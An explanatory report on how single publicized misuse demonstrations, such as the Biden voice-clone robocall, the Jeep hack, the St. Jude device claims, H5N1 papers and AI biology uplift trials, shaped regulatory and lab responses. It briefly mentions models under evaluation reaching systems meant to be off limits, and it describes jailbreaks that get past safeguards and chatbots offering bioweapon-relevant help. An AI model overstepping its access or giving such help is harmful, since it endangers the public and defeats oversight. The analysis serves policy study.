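# How single publicized AI misuse demonstrations shape regulatory and lab responses

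## What a misuse demonstration is and how one event can change policy

A misuse demonstration is a single event, staged or real, that shows people using an AI system to cause harm or getting it to help with harm. Examples include a researcher publishing a way to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot and a political consultant sending voters a fake recording of the president. Regulators and AI companies sometimes change rules or products within days of such an event, but they can go years without responding to aggregate risk evidence about the same danger. This is evidence of how often or how badly a harm occurs overall, such as incident counts, measurements of prevalence and controlled trials.

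One event can show that a harm is possible but not how common it is, so a regulator who acts on it alone is guessing at the size of the problem, though the guess may be reasonable. Political scientists have studied this pattern in nuclear accidents, oil spills and toxic waste since the 1980s, long before anyone applied it to AI.

### Kinds of demonstration

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines misuse as using an AI system to cause harm against its developers' intentions. This definition excludes products built to do harm, such as apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. Hoffmann concedes that the distinction is hard for outsiders to draw, because they often cannot tell which model a harmful product runs on.

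Some demonstrations are staged tests, in which researchers attack a system to find out whether the attack works, and nobody needs to get hurt. In one of Hoffmann's examples, experimenters found flaws in Tesla's Autopilot that could make a car accelerate and veer into oncoming traffic. Researchers control when the public hears about their tests. Many practice coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker first and publishing after a fix or a deadline.

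Real misuse has victims and usually a culprit. In 2023, users of the forum 4chan used a speech model from ElevenLabs to make hateful voice impersonations of celebrities. A company disclosure also concerns real misuse, but the developer reports it after seeing it among its own users. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, reported that state-sponsored hackers from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China had used ChatGPT for phishing. Outsiders usually have to take such accounts largely on trust because the company holds the logs. In an accident in testing, a model under evaluation does real damage or reaches a system that its testers meant to keep off limits. Nobody intended harm, so "misuse" fits loosely, but the event can alarm the public and officials in much the same way.

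Many staged tests of chatbots involve a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a class of harmful behaviors, while an ordinary one may unlock only a single narrow behavior. Developers use several layers of safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they also run safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check the model's inputs and outputs and block those they classify as dangerous. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes fast classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, slower and more thorough ones that review what the fast ones flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. Red-teaming is testing a system by attacking it to find and fix its flaws.

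Red-teaming does not find every weakness. Hoffmann notes that users got around ChatGPT's guardrails shortly after its release, and that such attacks still work on extensively tested models. A defense against one attack often fails against others of the same class. Tighter safeguards also make models less useful, because a model has little context for judging intent. Guardrails that stop it from writing phishing emails will likely stop it from writing some honest ones. A jailbreak alone is therefore weak evidence of danger, which depends much more on what the model then provides.

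Uplift is how much more a person can do with the AI system than with the tools already available. In 2020, two American operatives ran a robocall campaign without AI to discourage Black people from voting, and the federal telecoms regulator later fined them $5,134,000. Anyone with a script and a calling service could already make mass calls to suppress votes. Voice cloning adds a familiar and trusted voice, cheaply and quickly. This uplift is real but much smaller than the whole harm of the call, and viewers who see only the demonstration will tend to attribute all of that harm to the AI.

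### What the wider evidence measures

Controlled trials can measure uplift directly by giving one group the AI system and another only ordinary tools. Prevalence studies count how often a harm occurs in a known population. Both are slow and expensive, and for many AI harms, officials' main evidence comes from incident databases.

The best-known collection of AI incidents is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that relies on journalism and indexed more than 1,200 incidents between November 2020 and the autumn of 2025. Hoffmann, who based her study on it, warns that it overrepresents incidents that grab attention or touch on current debates. Slow harms, such as the effect of AI companions on human relationships, rarely appear because they don't happen on a particular day. She also found that most of the attacks on AI systems in the database took place in experiments and hurt nobody,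 so staged demonstrations add to the counts one would want to check them against.

The accuracy of press-based incident counts can be measured in at least one field, self-driving cars. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these mandatory reports with the database's press-derived incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the state recorded between zero and 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The paper also sorts each month into a phase of risk, such as "rare" or "rapidly expanding", once using the press record and once using the state's. The two labels matched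 in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

The result comes from a single domain with only 75 press-reported incidents over a decade, so it may not carry over to fields with denser coverage. The lack of data on total use is probably the more general problem. Reports can rise because each use has become more dangerous, because use has grown, or because journalists have become more interested, and nobody can tell these apart without figures like California's mileage data. No such figures exist for deepfakes (synthetic recordings or images of real people), so Abraham and colleagues had to estimate how widely the tools had spread from the number of users who had bookmarked them on the code-sharing site GitHub.

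The databases also differ in what they count. Sidhu and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near harms, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires that harm occurred. A published jailbreak with no victim may therefore count as an incident in the first but not the second. AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, unlike aviation and other mature high-risk fields.

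Even aggregate evidence sometimes gets noticed only after an event. Abraham and colleagues describe a 2026 post on the database's blog that declared deepfake fraud was now "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran a headline about fraud on an industrial scale and attributed the claim to a "study", though the underlying incidents had been public all along.

### Why one event can outweigh statistics

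Writers on technology policy use several overlapping terms for events that change it. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a wiki page from a group that researches the future of AI, distinguishes a "warning shot", which in its strict sense requires a global catastrophe, from a "trigger event", a shocking and well-publicized incident that dramatizes a problem. Its examples, some of which are based on light reading according to the page, suggest that the size of the harm does not reliably predict the size of the response. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which released too little radiation to cause measurable harm, no new American nuclear plant began construction for decades, though safety rules were already tightening and utilities had already canceled many plants. The cloning of Dolly the sheep harmed nobody and had little to do with genetically modified crops, but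 European opposition to those crops rose sharply afterward. Covid-19 killed millions, but according to the page, the suspicion that it came from a laboratory has not significantly changed policy on virus research.

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that problems, proposed solutions and political moods develop largely independently. Specialists work on their favored proposals for years with no particular crisis in mind. Occasionally a problem becomes pressing while the politics are favorable, and a "policy window" opens. Advocates then present the proposal they already have as a solution to that problem. Windows close quickly, because attention moves on or because officials feel they have done enough. In Kingdon's view, a dramatic event seldom makes a problem pressing by itself and usually strengthens a worry that people already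 had.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) and related work define a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, concentrates that harm in a place or community, and reaches the public and policymakers at about the same time. The timing matters a good deal because groups that benefit from the status quo normally keep an issue quiet by managing who learns what, and they cannot do so when everyone learns at once. Their opponents then gain recruits and a hearing, but only if such opponents exist. In the United States, an organized community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to make proposals, while hurricanes had no comparable community for much of the period Birkland studied.

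Timur Kuran, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, gave a less flattering explanation in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can recall an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A vivid case leads some people to voice alarm. Others, who know little about the subject, take that alarm as evidence of danger, and some go along to avoid looking callous. Each repetition makes the example easier to recall, which strengthens the belief and leads more people to repeat it. Activists or companies that stand to gain can encourage this process. Kuran and Sunstein's leading case is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls built beside a chemical dump. Fear about it in the late 1970s helped produce the federal Superfund law on toxic waste in 1980, though Kuran and Sunstein considered the evidence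 of illness thin.

None of these works concerns AI, but each implies something about how a response to a demonstration should look.

| Account | Speed | Target | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy windows (Kingdon) | Fast if a finished proposal is waiting; otherwise the window may close first | Whatever the waiting proposal covers, even if it fits the event loosely | Lasts if it becomes binding before attention moves on |
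| Focusing events (Birkland) | Attention comes at once; action depends on organized groups | The type of event that occurred and the failure it exposed | Lasts where a professional community keeps the lesson alive, and fades elsewhere |
| Availability cascades (Kuran and Sunstein) | Very fast, and faster as more people repeat the claim | The vivid image, even where other risks are larger | The belief can collapse on new information, while laws it produced remain |

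The accounts can all be partly true of one case, but they differ most clearly over whether a quick response is a bad sign. For Kingdon, speed suggests that somebody did the work beforehand, while for Kuran and Sunstein it suggests that nobody stopped to check. An observer can often tell which explanation fits by looking at whether the regulator already had a proposal under consideration before the event.

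### The New Hampshire robocall

On the evening of January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters got a call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. The voice used one of Biden's favorite words, "malarkey", and told them to save their vote for November. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, reconstructed the operation in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script, and an acquaintance produced the recording on January 20 with ElevenLabs software, for $150. A calling company placed 9,581 calls, the last at 7:12 p.m. Kramer had the calls display the phone number of a local Democrat who was running a campaign to write in Biden's name on the ballot. Her phone began ringing while the calls were going out, and she reported them to the state attorney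 general's office the next morning, as the story was reaching the national press.

FCC Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel proposed a response on January 31, according to the law firm Brownstein's client alert *FCC Declares AI-Generated Calls Subject to TCPA* (2023). On February 8, eighteen days after the calls, the commission released a unanimous ruling that took effect immediately. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which generally forbids calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the recipient has agreed to them.

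The FCC was able to act less than three weeks after Kramer's January 21 calls in large part because it needed no new law from Congress. It had also opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls on November 16, 2023, and had written then that voice cloning appeared to fall under the existing ban. Twenty-six state attorneys general endorsed that reading on January 16, five days before the calls, and no commenter opposed it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024) treats Rosenworcel's proposal as a response to both the calls and the attorneys general. Kramer later claimed that without him "these regulations would have never changed", but the record makes that hard to believe. Most likely the calls brought forward a decision that was already coming, much as Kingdon would expect.

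The event had more effect on how people described the decision. The FCC's press release, FCC (2024), announced that the agency had made AI-generated voices in robocalls "illegal". *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley, noted that such calls remain legal with consent, like other artificial-voice calls. The ruling cites two news stories as evidence that voice cloning was already hurting people, one on New Hampshire and one on scammers who imitate relatives, but it cites no estimate of how often either happens. This partly resembles the cascade Kuran and Sunstein describe. But the rule covers every AI voice call, including scams, so the vivid example did not narrow its scope.

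The penalties rested mostly on older law. The FCC proposed a $6 million fine against Kramer in May 2024 and imposed it in September. Fortune (2024) reported that the proposed fine was the agency's first involving generative AI. Staff had verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each, and doubled the total for the gravity of the conduct. The offense was the false caller ID, under a 2009 statute that applies regardless of the call's content. The cloned voice was further evidence of intent, and the FCC did not have to show that anyone had stayed home from the polls. Lingo Telecom, which put the calls onto the phone network, settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers more thoroughly.

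Kramer has paid far less money over the robocalls. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that he told jurors he had meant to send a wake-up call about AI. Elsewhere he compared himself to someone who sneaks through airport security to expose its flaws. By his own account, this was a staged test, but he told no one in authority, used real voters as his subjects, and kept silent for a month, until the man who made the recording went to the press. The defense also argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that Biden was not a declared candidate. In June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts, eleven of felony voter suppression and eleven of impersonating a candidate.

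The OECD's incident monitor, which counts incidents from press coverage and attaches AI-written labels to the articles, labeled coverage of one such case inconsistently. Its entry *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls impersonating Biden to suppress voters* (2025) gathers more than thirty articles from June 2025, over sixteen months after the calls. Two of the articles have the same headline about the acquittal, but the monitor labeled one an AI incident because the calls had misled voters, and the other not an incident because the jury had acquitted the consultant.

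A civil suit went further than the prosecution. The League of Women Voters, a civic group, and three voters sued Kramer and three companies under federal voting and robocall law and New Hampshire election law (court papers, League of Women Voters, 2025). The companies settled. Kramer never appeared, and on November 21, 2025, a federal judge ordered him to pay the voters $22,500. He told reporters he would not pay that or the FCC's fine (Insurance Journal, 2025).

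The FCC's broader plans have fared less well than its February ruling. It published a further proposal on AI calls in September 2024, but Ramer reported that by the time of the trial the agency was under a new administration and showed signs of moving toward looser rules. Many states had meanwhile passed laws on deepfakes in political campaigns. Those laws target the faking of candidates much more directly than the FCC's ruling did, but it is unclear how many of them were influenced by Kramer's calls.

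## The 2015 Jeep hack and the 2016 pacemaker report

Unlike Steve Kramer, many security researchers practice coordinated disclosure. Two of them shared their findings with a carmaker in 2014 and 2015, and then hacked a moving Jeep for a magazine. In 2016, a security firm that had found flaws in heart implants went instead to an investor who was betting against the manufacturer. Both episodes ended in large recalls, although regulators knew of no one harmed by a hacker.

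### The Jeep

Researchers had known for years that hackers could interfere with a car. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes how the industry responded to the earlier work. In 2010, academics stopped a car's engine and interfered with its brakes by sending messages over its internal network. Critics replied that anyone with that much access could simply cut a cable. The academics repeated the attacks remotely in 2011, but they did not name the car or fully explain their method, which put less pressure on the industry, according to Insurance Journal's *Staged Hacking Shows Vulnerability of Connected Vehicles* (2015). Chris Valasek, of the security firm IOActive, and Charlie Miller, an engineer at Twitter, then attacked a Ford and a Toyota from inside the cars. Toyota replied that the industry was concerned with wireless hacking from outside,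 and that it believed its systems were secure. The pair chose a 2014 Jeep Cherokee to show that remote attacks were still possible.

Officials also had some broader evidence from a 2014 Senate report, which found that only two of 16 carmakers could detect and respond to a hacking attack (cited in Claims Journal, 2015). The report measured companies' preparedness because nobody had yet reported hackers breaking into ordinary drivers' cars.

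Fiat Chrysler, which makes Jeeps, already knew about the weakness. Its American arm, FCA US (2015), wrote in a chronology for regulators that an outside test in January 2014 had shown that the cars' radios accepted commands from unverified sources. The supplier began work on a fix at once, and improved radios went into new cars from July 2014. Owners of 2013 and 2014 models didn't receive a fix for another year.

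Miller and Valasek first reported problems to the company in October 2014. In March 2015 they told the company that they could reach the car's controls through the radio and would present the work at a security conference in August. In May they reported that the attack worked over the cellular network, so an attacker could be anywhere in the country.

On July 15, Fiat Chrysler told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, that it planned a software update. The company released the update the next day without publicizing the flaw or the patch, according to Tom's Guide's *Chrysler Recalls 1.4 Million Cars for Remote-Hack Fix*. Owners had to download the software themselves or visit a dealer. Fiat Chrysler said it had contacted NHTSA after learning that the researchers planned to publish.

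*Wired* published its article on July 21. Its reporter, Andy Greenberg, had driven a Jeep along a highway near St. Louis while Miller and Valasek took control of it from miles away. They turned up the stereo, ran the wipers and cut the transmission. Later they disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch, as Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* recounts.

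NHTSA asked for a formal recall the same day. Fiat Chrysler agreed on July 23 to recall about 1.4 million vehicles, the first recall prompted by cybersecurity concerns. At about the same time, Sprint, the cellular carrier, blocked the long-range route into the cars, which protected even owners who took no action.

The article probably hastened the recall, but it's hard to say by how much. NHTSA had been talking to the company since July 15 and had received the researchers' paper on July 20, so it might have asked for a recall anyway. It also had reasons to be firm, since a government inspector had recently criticized it for slowness and it was already in a dispute with Fiat Chrysler over 23 earlier recalls, for which the company agreed to a $105 million penalty days later. The law requires carmakers to report a safety defect within five days of discovering it, and this flaw was 18 months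 old. Fiat Chrysler maintained that the flaw was not legally a defect and that it was recalling the cars out of caution, which left the legal question unsettled.

A recall required the company to contact every owner and report its progress. By July 2017 it had fixed 1,397,612 of 1,416,832 vehicles, or 98.6%, according to FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017). The regulator also investigated whether the fix worked and whether other models needed it, and the company added 7,810 vehicles.

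When that investigation opened, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015) listed no complaints, crashes or injuries. When it closed, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016) counted 30 reports from owners who suspected hacking, 26 of them made after the *Wired* article. Most concerned radios, navigation or air conditioning, and the agency confirmed none of the 30 as a hack. The number of reports alone would have suggested that car hacking surged after the article.

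Fiat Chrysler objected to the publication of "how-to" information that could help criminals. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the company also called the researchers' manipulation of its software "criminal action" and stressed that the hack had taken unusual expertise and long physical access to a vehicle. Miller and Valasek argued in their defense that carmakers had played down every earlier demonstration that stopped short of a remote attack on an unmodified car. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, said that copyright law discouraged independent research on car software and that carmakers had opposed an exemption for such research.

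Using a public highway is harder to defend, because the other drivers had not agreed to take part and a closed track would have shown the same flaw. In *Wired Jeep hack*, Hackett (2015) urged readers not to let the "stunt storytelling" overshadow the message.

### Legislation and guidance after the Jeep recall

Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced a car security bill on the day the article appeared. According to the announcement from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Security and Privacy in Your Car Act would have directed NHTSA and the Federal Trade Commission to set binding standards. Cars would have needed technology to detect and stop attacks in real time, and new ones would have carried a security rating on the window sticker. The bill built on Markey's 2014 report, and the announcement quoted Miller and Valasek in support, so the senators had evidently prepared the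 bill before the article came out. This fits Kingdon's account of proposals kept ready for a suitable event.

The Jeep hack was not enough to produce a law or a binding rule. ProPublica's *S.1806* (2015) records no action after the bill went to committee that day, and new versions in 2017 and 2019 got no further. NHTSA issued nonbinding guidance in October 2016, fifteen months after the hack. Its later edition, *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), is still voluntary. It advises carmakers to limit connections between wireless components and the systems that control braking and steering, which is directly relevant to the Jeep hack. Transport Topics reported that the two senators later complained of the agency's "dangerously reactive approach".

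Companies changed some of their practices. The main trade groups announced a center for sharing information about threats on July 14, a week before the article, so publicity about the hack could not have prompted it. Fiat Chrysler later began paying researchers who reported flaws privately. According to SecurityWeek, the company ruled Miller and Valasek's next findings ineligible because they had made them public.

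### The heart devices

MedSec, a medical device security research company, examined pacemakers and implanted defibrillators from several large manufacturers. *St. Jude Medical Could Have a Major Cybersecurity Problem* (Newmarker, 2016) reports that MedSec's researchers were stunned by how little security they found in St. Jude's products. Around May 2016, MedSec took its findings to Carson Block's investment firm, Muddy Waters, instead of to St. Jude. Muddy Waters is a short seller, which means it borrows shares, sells them, and profits if it can buy them back at a lower price. Block agreed to pay MedSec a licensing fee and a percentage of any profits, according to Lincoln Daily News (2016).

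Muddy Waters published its report on August 25, claiming that attackers could make the devices malfunction or drain their batteries. It predicted that St. Jude might lose nearly half its revenue for two years. St. Jude's shares fell more than 8% during the day and closed down 5% (Healthcare Innovation, *Muddy Waters Report*, 2016). Cardiovascular Business (2016) reported that Block also wanted to break up Abbott Laboratories' pending $25 billion takeover of St. Jude. By the following Monday the shares were only 3% below their earlier price. St. Jude denied the claims and sued both firms in September, alleging that they had spread false information to profit from the fall in its shares.

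Security experts objected to both the method and the evidence. Joshua Corman told The Security Ledger (*The Big Short*, 2016) that the report might contain enough information for others to reproduce the attacks, even though it left out technical details. He thought MedSec had gone about it poorly if its goal was safety, and that if its goal was profit, that profit might come "at the cost of safety". Fortune (2016) reported that Robert Graham accused Muddy Waters of "outright lies" and said it had written the report to scare investors in the short term.

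Medical device researchers and a cardiologist at the University of Michigan made the most specific challenge to the report five days after it came out. Muddy Waters had published a screenshot of error messages as proof that an attack had crashed a defibrillator. University of Michigan's *Holes found in report on St. Jude medical device security* (2016) explains that the team got the same messages from a working device of the same model when its wires were not connected to heart tissue. Kevin Fu, a computer scientist on the team, compared Muddy Waters' claim to blaming hackers for a keyboard that someone had forgotten to plug in. He called the report inconclusive, but did not say it was false. The trade publication MD+DI nonetheless ran the story under the headline *St. Jude Medical May Not Have a Cybersecurity Problem After All*.

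On January 9, 2017, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, confirmed flaws in the St. Jude bedside transmitter that sends data from a patient's implant to the doctor. According to the FDA notice reproduced in *Class 1 Recall* (Payne, 2017), someone who altered a transmitter could use it to drain an implant's battery or deliver inappropriate pacing or shocks. The agency knew of no patients who had been harmed, and it advised patients to keep using the transmitters because the health benefits outweighed the risk. St. Jude began sending out an automatic patch the same day.

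A government advisory, ICS-CERT's *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (2017), credited MedSec with discovering the transmitter flaw. It used stated criteria to score the flaw's severity at 8.9 out of 10, but added that an attack would take great skill. These findings supported much of what Muddy Waters had said about the devices, but they did not vindicate the screenshot or support the firm's forecast for the business. Abbott completed the takeover that month, still for $25 billion.

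The FDA then inspected a St. Jude plant and sent Abbott a warning letter in April. According to FDA's *Abbott (St Jude Medical Inc.) MARCS-CMS 519686* (2017), a security assessment that St. Jude commissioned in 2014 found several risks that were not adequately controlled, but the company's own ratings treated them as acceptable. The letter also described a battery defect that had contributed to at least one death. St. Jude had evidence of it in September 2011 but did not recall the affected defibrillators until October 2016, five years later. The patch for the transmitter flaws, which had no known victims, came four and a half months after the Muddy Waters report.

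In August 2017 the FDA approved another fix, this time for the pacemakers themselves, and classed it as a recall of 465,000 implanted devices in the United States. MedSec was again credited with finding the flaws. An attacker would have to be close to the patient, and doctors had to install the new software in person. The FDA notice reproduced in BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017) put the chance that an update would completely disable a device at 0.003%, based on earlier updates, or about 14 devices if every pacemaker were updated. The agency therefore left the decision to doctors and patients and advised against removing devices as a precaution.

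### What private notice, publicity and profit changed

Both companies learned of security problems privately from outside testers in 2014, but neither acted quickly, and both left many existing customers exposed. Miller and Valasek gave Fiat Chrysler a publication date when they reported their findings, and the company had a patch ready five days before the *Wired* article. The usual argument for disclosure deadlines is that they prompt this kind of response. The publicity then led to a recall that reached nearly all owners, few of whom would otherwise have heard of the update.

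The FDA's letter provides the best argument for MedSec's decision to bypass St. Jude, since a company that had discounted its own consultants' warnings might have discounted a stranger's too. But MedSec could have gone to the FDA or to the government team that later issued the advisories, instead of to a short seller. Going public first also left patients waiting months for a patch to flaws that were already public. It seems to have made St. Jude hurry as well, since the FDA faulted the company for releasing the transmitter patch before finishing its own checks that the fix was safe and effective.

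The financial arrangement made the findings harder to believe. A short seller gains when the price falls, even if the claims later prove false, so it has a motive to exaggerate and little reason to wait for a fix. Star Tribune's *Outside research team questions St. Jude hacking claims* reported that St. Jude's president attacked the accusers' "profit-seeking motives", though his own company had a $25 billion sale to protect. Miller and Valasek stood to gain professionally from attention, but their reward did not depend on Fiat Chrysler's share price, and the company never disputed that the flaw was real. A similar conflict of interest arose in 2026, when Amazon, an investor in the AI company Anthropic, reported a jailbreak of one of Anthropic's models.

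MedSec's financial stake was a good reason to check its work, and the Michigan team did so within days. But the team tested only one piece of evidence, and people who judged the whole report by that result were wrong about the devices until the FDA finished its own review.

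## Biological demonstrations from bird flu to protein design

Fiat Chrysler and St. Jude patched their products, which made the published details less useful to attackers. Biologists can rarely do the same, because a published method for making a virus more dangerous keeps working. They also have to decide what to publish before anyone knows how large the danger is.

Officials have few real cases of biological misuse of AI to draw on. Volz reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (New York Times, September 2026) that past examples had mostly come from research settings. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that policymakers should weigh modeling, simulation and adversarial testing as well as observed harms. In biology, policy decisions therefore depend heavily on how well researchers design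 their tests.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told an influenza conference that a "stupid" experiment had produced an airborne strain of H5N1 bird flu. The natural virus had killed roughly half of the people known to have caught it but did not spread easily from person to person. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts how the press seized on Fouchier's description of the new strain as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He had submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison had submitted a similar one to *Nature*. Both teams worked with ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people.

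The journals' editors consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts that advises the US government. In December 2011 its members unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, their main reason was that the risk of a deliberate attack outweighed the likely benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of birds. Accidents in laboratories that copied the work were a secondary worry.

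On December 20 the government asked the journals to omit details of the two H5N1 studies, a request that CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) described as unprecedented. The government had funded both studies through the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The agency's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) stressed the government's support for research on flu vaccines and treatments. Officials also promised a system for giving the full details to scientists with a legitimate need.

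In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that would make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They maintained that the research was safe and important but acknowledged the "intense public debate" it had caused. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* reports that they extended the pause and ended it a year after announcing it.

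The board changed its mind much sooner. Its members met again on March 29 and 30, 2012, to examine revised versions of both papers (NSABB, 2012). On the second day, they recommended publication (Butler and Ledford, *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*). The vote was unanimous for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's, which now made clear that his strain was less deadly to ferrets than the early publicity had suggested. The head of the NIH and the health secretary accepted full publication on April 20 (Akst, *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't*). The request for redaction had lasted four months, and officials had still not set up the promised system for sharing details privately.

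On March 29, the day before the board's reversal, the White House issued a policy on dual-use research, meaning research that could help people do harm as well as good. It required federal agencies to review the life-science projects they funded for seven kinds of risky experiment on 15 dangerous agents and toxins. Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, noted that the policy came out during the dispute. The timing alone would prove little, but the board had proposed a framework for oversight in June 2007. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, that proposal received no official response for more than four years, until the bird flu papers drew attention to the subject. This sequence fits Kingdon's account of policy windows.

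The review policy also outlasted the other responses and remained in force, with additions, until 2025. The government tightened the rules further after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox in 2014. That October, it stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it did not lift the ban until December 2017.

### Toxic molecules and a classroom exercise

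Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, uses AI to look for new drugs. For a Swiss conference on weapons threats, its scientists set a drug-design model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, the model proposed about 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. Urbina and colleagues described the test in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022). They made none of the molecules, and the toxicity scores were only predictions. The hardest parts of building a chemical weapon are making and handling the substance, so the figure of 40,000 is poor evidence that the model would help someone build one.

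The following year, a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked students without scientific training to find out whether chatbots could help someone cause a pandemic. *Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?* (Soice et al., 2023) reported that within an hour the chatbots had named four possible pandemic pathogens, as well as DNA suppliers that were unlikely to screen orders. The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, and nobody tested whether the advice was any good. It showed how readily the chatbots would discuss the subject, but not how much they helped.

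Both demonstrations preceded Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and it set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also directed agencies to make federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. The order names neither paper. The MIT group had recommended wider DNA screening, but the US health department had already published voluntary guidance on it in 2010, so the overlap between the group's recommendation and the order is only weak evidence of influence.

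The Senate hearings of 2023 suggest a different source for the concern. On July 25, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified before a subcommittee chaired by Senator Blumenthal, who had co-sponsored the car security bill in 2015. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI could enable many more people to carry out a biological attack. He based this warning on a six-month study Anthropic had run with biosecurity specialists.

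Officials also saw a demonstration in person. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a briefing in about 2023 by Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector. He brought materials and explained how AI could help someone identify potent agents and obtain what was needed to make them. Amodei's testimony and Casagrande's briefing reached policymakers directly, so they are more likely than the two papers to have influenced the order. Still, the briefing may not have changed the order's text, even though it came first.

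President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the government had already issued a DNA-screening framework under it.

### What controlled trials found

The first substantial trials of biological uplift appeared in January 2024, three months after the order. RAND, a research organization, had twelve small teams spend seven weeks planning a biological attack on paper, some with only the internet and others with a chatbot as well. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were.

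In *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024), OpenAI tested 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. These results counted against the more alarming readings of the MIT exercise, but both trials were too small to rule out a modest benefit and used models now long out of date.

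Newer models helped people much more with written and computer-based work. In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Opus 4. It described a trial in which participants wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those with Opus 4 scored 63%. Each group had only about ten people, but Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out that the model could give novices dangerous help, and released it with stricter safeguards. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio, found that novices with chatbots were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without them.

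Chatbots made much less difference in laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025, in which the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either chatbots or the internet alone. In the chatbot group, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the data, the researchers estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

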